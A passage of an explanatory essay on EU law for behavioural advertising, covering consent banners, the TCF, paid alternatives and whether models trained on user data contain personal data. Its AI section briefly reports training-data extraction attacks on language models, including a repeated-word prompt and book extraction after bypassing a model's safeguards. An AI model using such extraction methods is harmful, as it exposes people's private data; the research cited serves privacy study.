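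The authorities were slow to act before that. Meta relied on contract for almost five years, and other companies have waited longer for a decision. In September 2026 the Irish authority fined Google €403 million for using location data in adverts, a practice that critics had reported in 2018 (Rijo, 2026, *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018*). In October, Norway fined Xandr, an advertising technology company owned by Microsoft, €8.5 million over data from the dating app Grindr, six years after the complaint, according to noyb's *Privacy win*. A company can therefore earn money for years from processing that is later found to have had no legal basis.

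### Where profiling may not need consent

The case for legitimate interest is much stronger for some profiling, such as fraud detection. Suppose someone runs a program that clicks on the bicycle advert 400 times in an hour, costing the shop €800. The exchange can detect this only by comparing the times and sources of clicks, which means processing data about honest visitors such as Marta as well. Asking for consent would be pointless, because the fraudster would refuse. Recital 47 expressly recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary for it.

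The 2023 judgment is consistent with this. The Court accepted that keeping a network secure could justify even Meta's combination of data, but told the German court to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook for that purpose. The exchange should therefore keep its fraud records only as long as it needs them. It should not use them to choose adverts, because it would then be relying on security to justify advertising that its own interest could not justify.

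The case for acting without consent is harder to make for recommendations on a company's own service, but it is still a good one. The news site uses what Marta reads while logged in to fill the "read next" box. She can see that the site does this and would probably be surprised if it didn't. The records stay with a company she chose to deal with, and a wrong guess does her little harm. If the site also offers a simple way to turn the feature off and deletes old records, her interests may not outweigh the site's interest in showing people articles they want to read.

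The Court found that a personalised feed did not appear necessary for a contract with Facebook, but did not examine whether legitimate interest could justify one. It accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights given the scale of Meta's data collection. In guidelines that the EDPB endorsed in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party wrote that companies would find it difficult to rely on legitimate interest for intrusive marketing profiling, such as tracking people across websites and devices. This implies that less intrusive profiling would be easier to justify. Under the EDPB's October 2024 draft guidelines on legitimate interest, the result also depends on the circumstances.

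The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, gives some indirect support. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. The EU legislature evidently expected that other versions might use profiling, though the DSA leaves the legal basis for that profiling to the GDPR.

The two main objections are that reading habits can reveal someone's politics or health, and that the argument works only for data the site already has. To read a cookie for its recommendations, the site normally needs consent under the ePrivacy rule. In October 2026 France's CNIL fined the retailer Fnac €7 million because its app, which 37,400 people used each day, kept sending tracking data after users had refused consent. Rijo (2026) reports in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* that trackers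 used for recommendations require consent. The fine does not concern sites that rely only on their own server records, but it shows how easily a company can come to need consent by adding a tracker.

Some light personalisation of adverts may also be possible without consent. When Norway banned Meta's behavioural advertising in 2023, it still allowed adverts based on details users had put in their profiles, such as age, gender and town. Someone who has entered "Lisbon" in a profile is more likely to expect adverts from shops in Lisbon than adverts based on how long she looked at a photo. However, the CJEU's sentence about users' expectations covers personalised advertising in general and makes no exception for such details.

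For email marketing, Article 13(2) of the ePrivacy Directive lets a company that obtained a customer's email address during a sale advertise its own similar products, provided the customer can easily opt out. In *Inteligo Media* (2025), the CJEU applied this rule to a Romanian publisher whose readers had created free accounts and received a newsletter. It held that a company that meets the rule's conditions does not need a separate legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Marta's news site could probably send her a similar newsletter without asking for consent. But the case was not about profiling, so it doesn't cover adverts based on her reading history.

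### Consent and mixed sensitive data

Consent is the only legal basis left for the exchange and the bidder. Marta must have agreed both to the cookie and to what each company does with the records afterwards. The EDPB considers that when a company needs consent to read a device, consent will usually also be the right basis for the later use of the data. One banner can ask for both consents if it explains both the cookie and the later use.

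The CJEU accepted that users can validly consent to data processing by a dominant company such as Meta. But it treated dominance as an important factor in deciding whether they agree freely, because they may feel unable to refuse. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need, without having to leave the network. The Court also thought that Meta should ask separately about data from Facebook and data from elsewhere, since users don't expect the network to collect data from elsewhere. Meta must prove that the consent was valid.

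A company has fewer legal grounds to choose from when the data are sensitive. The Court held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the Article 9 prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. If the exchange can't separate Marta's page views about her health from the rest, it needs an exception under Article 9(2) for all of them. Those exceptions don't include legitimate interest or an ordinary contract, so even a company that would pass the balancing test may need explicit consent.

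Meta could not rely on Article 9's exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public". The Court held that visiting a website does not make information public in this sense, and that clicking "Like" does so only if the person has clearly chosen to show the information to an unlimited number of people.

Authorities and courts applied the rules on sensitive data to advertising in 2026. In decisions dated 24 September, Berlin's data protection authority found that four German parties, the CDU, the SPD, the Greens and the Left, had breached the GDPR in 2021 by using voters' political interests to target them with Facebook adverts (Rijo (2026), in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*). The decisions show that advertisers can be responsible as well as platforms. Judges in Cologne relied on Article 9 when they restricted Snap's use of conversations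 with its chatbot, My AI, for advertising (Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*). People may tell a chatbot about an illness much more directly than their browsing would reveal it.

### Schrems v Meta

Even with valid consent, a company cannot use everything it knows about someone for advertising. Max Schrems regularly received Facebook adverts aimed at gay people, although he had not mentioned his sexual orientation on his profile. According to *Data Protection* (2024), by the law firm Chrysostomides Advocates & Legal Consultants, Meta obtained data about his visits to other websites through cookies, social plug-ins and pixels. He sued in Austria, where the Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether Meta could use all such data for adverts, regardless of the data's age or type.

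In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU ruled on 4 October 2024 that data minimisation does not allow a company to combine and analyse all the personal data it holds in order to target adverts, with no time limit and no distinction between kinds of data. This applies whether the data comes from the platform itself or from elsewhere. The Court considered storing users' data for an unlimited period for this purpose a disproportionate interference with their rights (Lewis Silkin, 2024).

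The operative part of the ruling doesn't mention consent, but the minimisation principle is in Article 5 of the GDPR, which applies whatever the legal basis. Schrems's lawyer also said that the limits apply even when users agree to the adverts (Meyer, 2024, *Meta faces new limits on ad-targeting in Europe*). So if Marta clicks "accept", she may permit the bidder to choose adverts for her, but it must still limit the data it uses.

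The Court did not set a maximum period or list the types of data that a company may use. In Marta's case, the click prediction used only two signals, recent cycling articles and prices viewed at a bicycle shop, which the bidder can calculate from a short log. The bidder would struggle to explain why it needs five years of her reading about her health, her town and her children's school to sell her a bicycle. Older records might improve the prediction slightly, but if any improvement justified using them, the principle would not limit what companies use.

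Schrems had also mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as data from partner websites, to personalise his adverts. Even if he had made that statement public, this did not extend to his browsing.

The case then returned to Austria, where the Supreme Court ordered Meta to give Schrems full access to his data and, according to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court*, to stop showing him personalised adverts. PPC Land dates the judgment to 26 November 2025. AFP's *Austria rules against Meta in marathon online privacy case* (2025) quotes the court's statement that "personalised advertising and the use of personal data are prohibited without consent". This is accurate as a description of Meta's advertising, but taken literally, the second half repeats the common mistake that the GDPR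 always requires consent to use personal data. Companies lawfully use personal data without consent every day.

### Adverts that consent cannot make lawful

The DSA goes further and bans two kinds of advertising on online platforms. Article 26(3) bans adverts based on profiling with sensitive data. Article 28(2) bans adverts based on profiling with a user's personal data if the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Neither ban has an exception for consent, so a 16-year-old cannot agree to such adverts, and neither can a parent on the child's behalf.

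A platform can still show a teenager a bicycle advert beside a cycling video, because matching an advert to the content around it doesn't require profiling. The DSA also doesn't oblige platforms to collect more personal data to find out a user's age. This avoids an identity check for every user, but it gives platforms some reason not to check ages too closely. A platform would still struggle to claim it was uncertain whether a user was a minor if the user had entered 2012 as their birth year.

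The ban on using sensitive data led LinkedIn in 2024 to stop letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they belong to. Civil society organisations had complained that the groups could reveal sensitive information such as political opinions, and the European Commission had asked LinkedIn for an explanation.

Both bans apply only to online platforms, which store what users provide and distribute it to the public, as social networks, video sites and marketplaces do. Small companies are generally exempt. A newspaper's website is not a platform just because readers can comment on articles, so Marta's news site is probably outside the bans. The exchange probably is too, since it auctions advertising space without publishing users' content. If the exchange profiles a 15-year-old on a news site, the absolute ban that protects the same teenager on a video platform may not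 apply, but the GDPR still requires a legal basis and gives children special protection.

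## What makes consent to tracking valid

The exchange and the bidder may track Marta only if her click on "accept" counts as consent. Suppose the news site's banner has two buttons, "Accept all" and "Customise", and a link to a list of 600 partners. One of the stated purposes is "develop and improve services".

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Consent that fails any of these conditions is invalid. The ePrivacy rule on cookies uses the same definition of consent.

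### Testing one banner

Marta's click on "Accept all" is probably unambiguous. Someone who keeps scrolling, or who leaves a pre-ticked box alone as in *Planet49*, has not clearly agreed to anything.

To give informed consent, Marta must know at least who the controllers are and what they want the data for. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, a company must also name every controller that will rely on the consent. The news site does name them, but at ten seconds a name, Marta would need 100 minutes to read the list, without opening any privacy policies. In *Planet49*, the CJEU required information from which users can easily work out the consequences of agreeing, which a list that almost nobody can finish hardly provides. IAB Europe (2026) warns publishers in its Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) policies that an "unjustifiably large number" of partners may affect users' ability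 to make informed choices, but neither those policies nor the GDPR sets a maximum.

The purpose is a bigger problem, because consent must be specific. The Article 29 Working Party wrote in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague without more detail. One of the TCF's standard purposes is "Develop and improve services", and banners must make a standard explanation of it available. According to that explanation, information about people's activity can help to improve products and build new ones, but the purpose excludes improving user profiles. Its two examples are an advert format for slow mobile connections and a way of showing adverts on a new type of device. Only the guidance for companies mentions the "creation of new models and algorithms through machine learning".

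Marta could therefore read the whole explanation without learning that 600 companies may train models on her clicks. IAB Europe could reply that a model is a kind of product and that companies don't have to explain their technology. But the same phrase covers both repairing a slow advert and building a new click predictor, and she might accept the repair but refuse the predictor, so her consent to the predictor is doubtful. Companies may also claim a legitimate interest for this purpose, in which case Marta has to object as well as refuse consent.

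Consent is not freely given if someone has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. Under Article 7(4), it also matters whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need. A reader may be able to refuse tracking and still read the news, but only after opening "Customise". In January 2023, an EDPB task force reported that the vast majority of authorities considered a banner unlawful if it offers "accept" without a way to refuse on the same screen. A few disagreed because the ePrivacy rule does not mention a refuse button. The policies of IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, require buttons to accept and to customise on the first screen, but do not require one to refuse. A banner can therefore follow the industry's rules and still fail to obtain valid consent in the view of most authorities.

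The bidder must be able to prove Marta's consent even though it never dealt with her. France's CNIL fined the advertising company Criteo €40 million in June 2023, partly because Criteo could not show that people it had tracked on other companies' websites had agreed. A record of Marta's "yes" is some evidence, but it does not show what the banner looked like, so the bidder would also have to check its partners' banners.

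IAB Europe requires a link or icon that reopens the consent banner so that users can withdraw consent. If the banner had a button for accepting everything, it must also have one for withdrawing everything at once. After withdrawal, a bidder in an ad auction must stop using the data, but under Article 7(3) its earlier use remains lawful if the consent was valid.

### How a click becomes a signal

A publisher usually uses a consent management platform to run its banner. This is a company whose software displays the choices and records the answers. For sites that use the TCF, the software takes the partners' details from IAB Europe's register. Rijo (2026), in *Global Vendor List*, reports 953 registered companies. Each has a permanent number and declares whether it relies on consent or legitimate interest for each of 11 purposes.

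When Marta clicks "Accept all", the software writes her answers into the TC String, a row of ones and zeros in compressed form. One part of the string has a position for each purpose, and another has a position for each company. If the bidder is company number 612, it needs a 1 for the purpose "use profiles to select personalised advertising" and a 1 at position 612 in the company part before it can use Marta's history to choose an advert. The exchange includes the string in its bid request, and the bidder is supposed to check both positions before it looks up k-907. If either is 0, it must not use her history.

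The string does not stop the bidder from looking at the data anyway. Websites send ordinary advertising requests with a refusal attached and leave the recipients to discard the data, which *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls a fundamental design flaw. IAB Europe forbids a company to pass personal data to another registered company that lacks a legal basis, and it can suspend or expel companies that break its rules. But the misuse would happen on the bidder's own servers, where neither Marta nor the news site can see it.

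A company may also receive data about someone who has never seen its name. The string records which version of the register the banner used, so a company that joined later can tell that Marta never saw it listed. But until recently, some companies could not tell whether a 0 meant that a user had objected to their legitimate interest or had never seen their name. The difference mattered for fraud detection, which users cannot refuse within the TCF but must be told about. According to IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025), every string created since 1 March 2026 must include a separate list of the companies that the banner disclosed. The list does not help with companies outside the framework, and a registered company may pass data to one of them if it has "a justified basis" for believing that the recipient has a legal basis.

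Withdrawals of consent reach companies slowly. If Marta changes her mind on the news site, the software writes a new consent string, but the bidder sees it only when it next receives a request about her browser. If she never returns, the bidder may never see the new string. IAB Europe tells companies that cannot receive updates in real time to check regularly whether their permission is still valid, and to stop using the data after a limited period if they can't confirm it.

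In *Proximus* (2022), a case about telephone directories, the CJEU held that when several controllers rely on the same consent, a person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. That controller must then take steps to inform the others. By the same reasoning, the news site should notify the exchange and the bidder without waiting for Marta's next visit. The recipients then have to act on the notice. The CNIL found that when people withdrew consent, Criteo stopped showing them personalised adverts but kept their identifiers and browsing records.

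Accepting cookies on one site, by contrast, can wrongly lead to tracking on others. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) reports that after a user accepted tracking cookies on one site, those cookies were still sent to trackers when the user visited other sites, before the user had answered the banners there. Marta may answer each site separately, but the exchange uses the same ID for her, u-48213, on all of them.

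### The Belgian case after the CJEU's ruling

After the CJEU ruled in *IAB Europe*, the case returned to the Market Court, part of the Brussels court of appeal, which confirmed the €250,000 fine against IAB Europe on 14 May 2025. The court followed the CJEU on the TC String and joint control, but did not accept that IAB Europe was also a controller for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, the technical protocol for bid requests (Belgian Data Protection Authority, *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case*, 2025).

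The court also found that IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing the strings, so the system for recording consent was processing personal data unlawfully. It further found that IAB Europe had not told users who it was, what it did with their data or how long it kept the data. Debusseré and Roex quote these findings in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*.

Both sides called the result a success. IAB Europe emphasised that the court had annulled the authority's 2022 decision. Debusseré and Roex, who represented the complainants, replied that the court had annulled it on only three points, two of them procedural defects that the court then corrected itself. The wording they quote supports them, since the court annulled the decision only "to the extent" of those points and kept the penalties.

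The judgment concerned version 2.0 of the TCF and IAB Europe's own duties, so it did not make every TCF banner unlawful. In 2024, IAB Europe added a standard notice explaining that companies save and share people's privacy choices on the basis of legitimate interest. This may answer part of the court's criticism, but the court has not ruled on it.

In January 2023, the Belgian authority approved a plan for bringing the framework into line with the law and gave IAB Europe six months to carry it out. The Market Court annulled that approval in January 2026 because the plan assumed that IAB Europe was also responsible for what companies do with the data afterwards (IAB Europe, 2026). The authority had also failed to hear IAB Europe before deciding. It now has to make a new decision, and none appears to have been published by early December 2026. The changes IAB Europe must make are therefore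 still unsettled almost five years after the original decision.

### What experiments and audits show

Small changes to a consent banner can have large effects on how many people accept tracking. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues asked 40 people to install a browser extension that showed them different banners on the websites they visited. Removing the refuse button from the first screen raised the acceptance rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the participants were browsing as usual.

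Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran a larger set of experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. People accepted more often when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if every option were off by default and people had to choose by purpose. This suggests that high acceptance rates depend heavily on design, but it doesn't mean that 99.9% of visitors object to tracking, because many people ignore banners altogether.

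More cookie banners now offer a way to refuse. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Of the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, 2.94% offered a way to refuse in September 2018 and 30.66% in September 2024. The study counted a refuse option on any screen, so fewer sites would have met the stricter test that most regulators apply. The archives also missed about half the banners the researchers found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

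Dimova and colleagues think regulators contributed to the improvement. At the end of 2021, the CNIL fined Google and Facebook because refusing cookies was harder than accepting them, and more French sites then added refuse buttons. Across countries, the share of banners with a refuse option correlated with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42), and more strongly with whether the national authority had published guidance (r = 0.62). In September 2024, 61% of banners in Denmark had a refuse option, compared with 14% in Lithuania. These correlations do not prove that regulators caused the change, since countries where people care more about privacy may have both more active authorities and better banners. One of the study's authors works for the CNIL.

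Nouwens and colleagues reached a different conclusion in another large study, which examined the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 31 countries in 2025. They considered only 15% of consent banners minimally compliant and found little evidence that guidance and fines had made a difference. They thought the choice of consent platform mattered more. Dimova and colleagues attribute most improvements to website owners, because banners improved at a similar pace whether or not a site used an outside platform. But in 2024, 55% of banners from the platform Cookiebot had a refuse option, compared with 13% of those from Cookies Consent. Website owners can change a platform's settings, but many may keep the defaults, so regulating a few large platforms could still improve many banners.

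A refuse button is of little use if the site keeps tracking visitors who click it. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted the requests that web pages sent to known trackers. Sites with a banner averaged 43.4 requests before the visitor had chosen anything, 218.5 after the visitor accepted, and 44.5 after the visitor refused. Refusing therefore prevents much of the tracking that accepting would allow, but on average it does not stop the requests that sites were already making. Of the 602 sites where the researchers' software managed to refuse, 62% made more tracker requests afterwards than before.

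Some requests to trackers may be lawful because they serve an exempt purpose such as security. The average barely rose after a refusal, so many of the increases must have been small or balanced by decreases elsewhere. Still, an earlier study cited in the same work found that 65.4% of sites with a refuse option used analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor refused.

### Paying to refuse

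Some companies let people refuse tracking only if they pay. The consent of those who accept tracking instead can be unambiguous and easy to prove, so the main question is whether it is freely given.

In November 2023, Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram either to accept behavioural adverts or to pay for a version without them, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 in its phone apps. Meta relied on a phrase in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, where the CJEU wrote that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The phrase allows a company to charge in some cases, but "if necessary" implies that a fee needs a reason, and the Court did not explain what would make one appropriate.

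The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) concluded that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if paying is the only alternative to tracking. Someone who can't afford the fee and leaves Facebook may lose contact with friends, local groups and customers, which is a detriment even though nobody forces them to accept. The board did not ban fees, but it advised platforms to consider also offering a free option with adverts that don't use behavioural profiling, such as adverts matched to the content on the page. Meta challenged the opinion, but in April 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the opinion was not binding.

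The Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms. Article 5(2) requires them to get people's consent before combining their data across services, and to offer those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version. On 23 April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had made users choose between paying and accepting the combining of their data, without offering such a version. The fine covered March to November 2024.

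In November 2024, Meta cut the web price to €5.99 and added a free option with "less personalised ads", based on details such as age, gender and location and on what the person was viewing at the time. Some of these adverts could not be skipped for several seconds, so people who refused full personalisation had to wait. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to offer a new choice from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission said it would monitor how the change worked in practice. Whether people choose freely may depend more on how unpleasant a platform makes a third option than on whether that option exists.

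#### The publishers' case

Newspapers used this model before Meta did. The Austrian daily *Der Standard* introduced it in 2018, and Germany's data protection authorities accepted it in principle in 2023, provided that the paid version was equivalent and its price was in line with the market. Publishers argue that journalism costs money and that nobody has a right to read it free. They say readers can pay, accept tracked adverts, which earn more than untracked ones, or go to another newspaper. In their view, requiring a free version without tracking would force them to give away part of their income.

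This argument is stronger for Marta's news site than for Facebook, because she can read about cycling elsewhere without losing touch with anyone. It weakens as more publishers adopt the model. If she regularly reads 20 sites and each charges €5 a month, refusing tracking costs her €100 a month.

The size of the fee also matters. Suppose Marta sees 500 adverts a month on the news site, which earns €6 per thousand adverts with tracking and €4 without. Tracking her earns the site an extra €1 a month. If the site charges €5 for a version without any adverts, €3 of that fee replaces lost advertising income. But a free version with untracked adverts would cost the site only €1. A publisher with real figures like these would struggle to justify not offering that version, although the gap could be larger for a site that depends heavily on targeted adverts.

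Rijo (2026), in *Explaining consented data*, reports that sites that ask visitors to accept tracking or pay a fee record consent from 99.9% of them, while only 0.16% to 7% want to be tracked. This gap makes it hard to believe that the fee leaves visitors a free choice. It does not prove that the consent is invalid, since people can freely accept something they would rather avoid, such as paying for a newspaper.

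Offering a paid version does not make the consent specific either. IAB Europe's policies let a site with a paid alternative omit the separate choices for each purpose and company. The Austrian authority found in 2023 that *Der Standard* could not ask its readers for blanket consent, and according to noyb, a court upheld this in 2025. Marta may be willing to see targeted adverts to support the newspaper without wanting 600 companies to develop new products with her data.

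### Whether consent can do this job

Some critics think better banners would not solve the problem. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that even careful people cannot manage their privacy one company at a time, because there are too many companies and the harm often arises when somebody later combines data that seemed harmless. Marta cannot predict what the bidder may infer next year from an article she opens today. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum added in 2014 that people who consent can reveal things about those who don't. If a network learns from consenting users which behaviour suggests pregnancy, it can make the same guess about other people from very little data.

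These critics favour limits that apply whatever people click, such as the Digital Services Act's ban on targeting adverts at minors. Zuiderveen Borgesius proposed both stricter enforcement of consent and bans on some practices in the 2014 thesis. The objection to bans is that they also bind people who would knowingly accept tracking, and that they require legislators to decide which uses are harmful enough to prohibit.

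People who want to repair the consent system can cite the growth in refuse buttons as evidence that the rules work better when authorities enforce them. Dimova and colleagues support a mandatory browser signal of the kind the Council removed from the Digital Omnibus. LexisNexis' *EU advertising consent after Brussels Market Court* (2025) describes Consenter, a rival to the TCF from the German professor Max von Grafenstein. The browser tool lets people manage their consent choices in one place, and Germany's federal data protection commissioner recognised it in October 2025. But websites do not have to accept the choices people make in it, and those that earn more from confusing banners have little reason to.

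IAB Europe would prefer to rely less on consent. *Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it wants regulators to give companies credit for privacy technology, such as encryption, when they set fines and assess legitimate interest. That could reward a company that measures its adverts without seeing individual histories. The exchange would still need a banner to get consent to read u-48213, however well it protects the records afterwards.

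Fixing consent banners might also affect advertisers in much the same way as a ban on tracking. If the estimate by Utz and colleagues is roughly right, very few people would agree to tracking if banners had every option off by default and a separate choice for each purpose. Unlike a ban, this would still let those few people agree, but advertisers could no longer rely on tracking everyone else.

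## Whether the rules follow the data into AI training

The GDPR ties a legal basis to a purpose, so Marta's one "accept" may permit some uses of her data and not others. Suppose her consent to personalised adverts was valid, so the bidder lawfully holds a year of her clicks. The bidder uses them to choose her next advert and to retrain the model that predicts clicks, and a lab offers to buy them to train a language model.

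### Four acts and two models

A company that builds AI from behavioural data collects the data, stores it, trains a model on it and then uses the model, often on people whose data it was not trained on. Each of these steps may need its own legal basis.

The table compares the bidder's ad-ranking model with a language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word fragment) and can then write about almost anything. It shows the most likely legal grounds for each under current law.

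| Act | Ad-ranking model trained on clicks | Language model trained on posts or chats |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Consent to read the device, and usually to track | Often contract or legitimate interest, since users send the text themselves |
| Keeping | Only as long as the stated purpose requires | The same, though a chat history may be part of the service |
| Training | Usually consent that covers training | Legitimate interest may be enough |
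| Using the model on a person | Consent, if the targeting relies on tracking across sites | Contract for answering the user, and a separate ground for choosing adverts |

The columns differ mainly because the data come from different sources. A lab that trains a language model on tracked browsing has the same problems as the bidder. A news site that ranks articles using its own server logs has a stronger case for relying on legitimate interest.

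Companies like to store logs in case they are useful for a future model. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, which the board finalised on 10 November, an interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". An interest in training a model that nobody has planned yet hardly qualifies.

### Whether consent to adverts covers training

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This is the principle of purpose limitation. It doesn't forbid every new purpose. Article 6(4) tells the company to consider:

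- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The CJEU judgment closest to model training is *Digi* (2022). After a server failure, a Hungarian telecoms company copied customer records into a test database. The company forgot to delete the copy, and a hacker later accessed it and reported the weakness. The Court held that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of carrying out customers' contracts, because a faulty database can harm the service. But the company broke the separate rule on how long data may be stored by keeping the copy after the tests.

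By analogy, the news site can probably use its reading logs to tune its "read next" box. Selling Marta's clicks to a lab to train a general language model is much further from the original purpose. She has no relationship with the lab, a year of her reading may reveal an illness, and customers could use the model for anything from translation to hiring. Replacing her cookie ID with a random number would be a safeguard, but it wouldn't solve these problems, so the sale would probably fail the test.

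The bidder may not be allowed to apply the test. Article 6(4) sets it out for processing that does not rest on consent. In its 2021 guidelines on connected cars, the EDPB took the position that data collected with consent under the ePrivacy rule can serve another purpose only with new consent or under a specific law. Otherwise a company could ask permission for one thing and then do another. Article 6(4) doesn't expressly exclude data collected with consent, so a court could disagree, but the board's position fits the CJEU's ruling in *Planet49* that consent must relate to specific processing.

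Consent to "personalised ads" therefore does not cover training a general model. Whether it covers training the ad-ranking model itself is less clear. EDRi argues that training is intrinsically linked to the purpose for which a company deploys the system, so companies should not treat it as a separate purpose. EDRi intends this argument to limit reuse, and it does limit the lab, because a general model has no single purpose that Marta could have accepted. But the bidder could use the same argument to claim that she agreed to the training when she agreed to the adverts. The safer view is that a banner must mention training, since few people would guess that accepting personalised ads also means helping to train a model to predict strangers' clicks.

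### Whether a model contains personal data

If a trained model is personal data, storing or selling it needs a legal basis too. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models contain no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and leaves only numbers that express how tokens tend to follow one another, so nothing in the model relates to Marta. On this view, she would have rights over the training data and over what the model writes about her, but not over the model.

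The EDPB declined to adopt this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, which it issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The company has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and document its tests against known attacks. A model built to provide information about the people whose data it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

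#### Evidence from language models

Experiments support the board's caution. Carlini and colleagues (2021) generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 samples they suspected were copied from the training data. They confirmed that 604 contained copied text, in some cases including private people's names and contact details. Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to output training data instead, and $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct passages.

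Later models memorise text too. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and about three quarters of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any. Both models date from early 2025.

However, a famous book is a poor guide to Marta's posts because the internet contains many copies of it. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model's storage capacity is also limited. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number adjusted during training). A model with eight billion parameters could then hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, it could store an average of about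 0.002 bits per token, so it would have to lose nearly everything about most of its training data.

A low average rate of memorisation does not help someone whose details the model did keep. A model is much more likely to memorise a phone number that Marta posted under 50 classified adverts than a comment she made once. Companies also often train a finished model further on a smaller set of chats, going through the set several times, which makes memorisation more likely.

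In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a copyright claim that the music rights organisation GEMA had brought against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them, even though the models stored the lyrics only as numbers. Copyright and data protection law have different tests, but the judgment weakens the argument that a set of numbers cannot contain a text.

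#### Ad-ranking models

The bidder's simple click predictor has three weights, learned from millions of people, and nobody could recover Marta's clicks from them. But a weight for a rare signal can reveal them. Suppose the bidder adds a signal for reading a certain parish newsletter, and Marta is the only person in the log who reads it. The weight for that signal starts at 0, and only her line in the log changes it. With the step size and the 4.7% prediction from the earlier example, the weight moves to about +0.095 if she clicks on the bicycle advert and to about −0.005 if she ignores it. Anyone who can read the model and knows that she reads the newsletter can tell whether she clicked.

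A larger recommendation model that learns a set of numbers for each user ID might store 64 for u-48213. These numbers summarise what Marta tends to click, and the company looks them up to decide what she sees. If singling someone out counts as identifying them, the numbers are personal data as clearly as the log is. An ad-ranking model can therefore contain more personal data about her than a language model a thousand times its size, though the data are easier to find and delete.

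#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can limit what a model learns from any one record. It adds random noise during training so that including a record makes any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a very small added probability. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a language model with one billion parameters, has an ε of 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, which gives a factor of about 7.4. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

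The guarantee applies to each passage, not to each person. If Marta's posts fill five passages, the limit for all of them together is e^10, or about 22,000, which guarantees her almost no protection. The actual risk may be far lower, but the company would have to show that with tests.

### What withdrawing consent can achieve

If Marta withdraws her consent, the bidder can no longer use her clicks in new training. Under Article 17 she can also have them erased if no other legal ground applies. But withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful, so what happens to the existing model depends on whether it contains her data.

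If the model is anonymous, the bidder can keep using it. If it has a row for u-48213, the bidder can delete the row in seconds. The effect of her clicks on the shared weights will usually fade too if the bidder regularly trains a new model from the current log. If the bidder only keeps updating the old weights, a trace of her clicks may remain, but it will usually be too faint to reveal anything about her.

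Removing a memorised phone number from a language model is harder. Retraining without the number works but can cost millions of euros for a large model, so companies generally prefer to block the number in the model's output. The filter hides Marta's number from ordinary users, but not from someone who gets around it or downloads the model.

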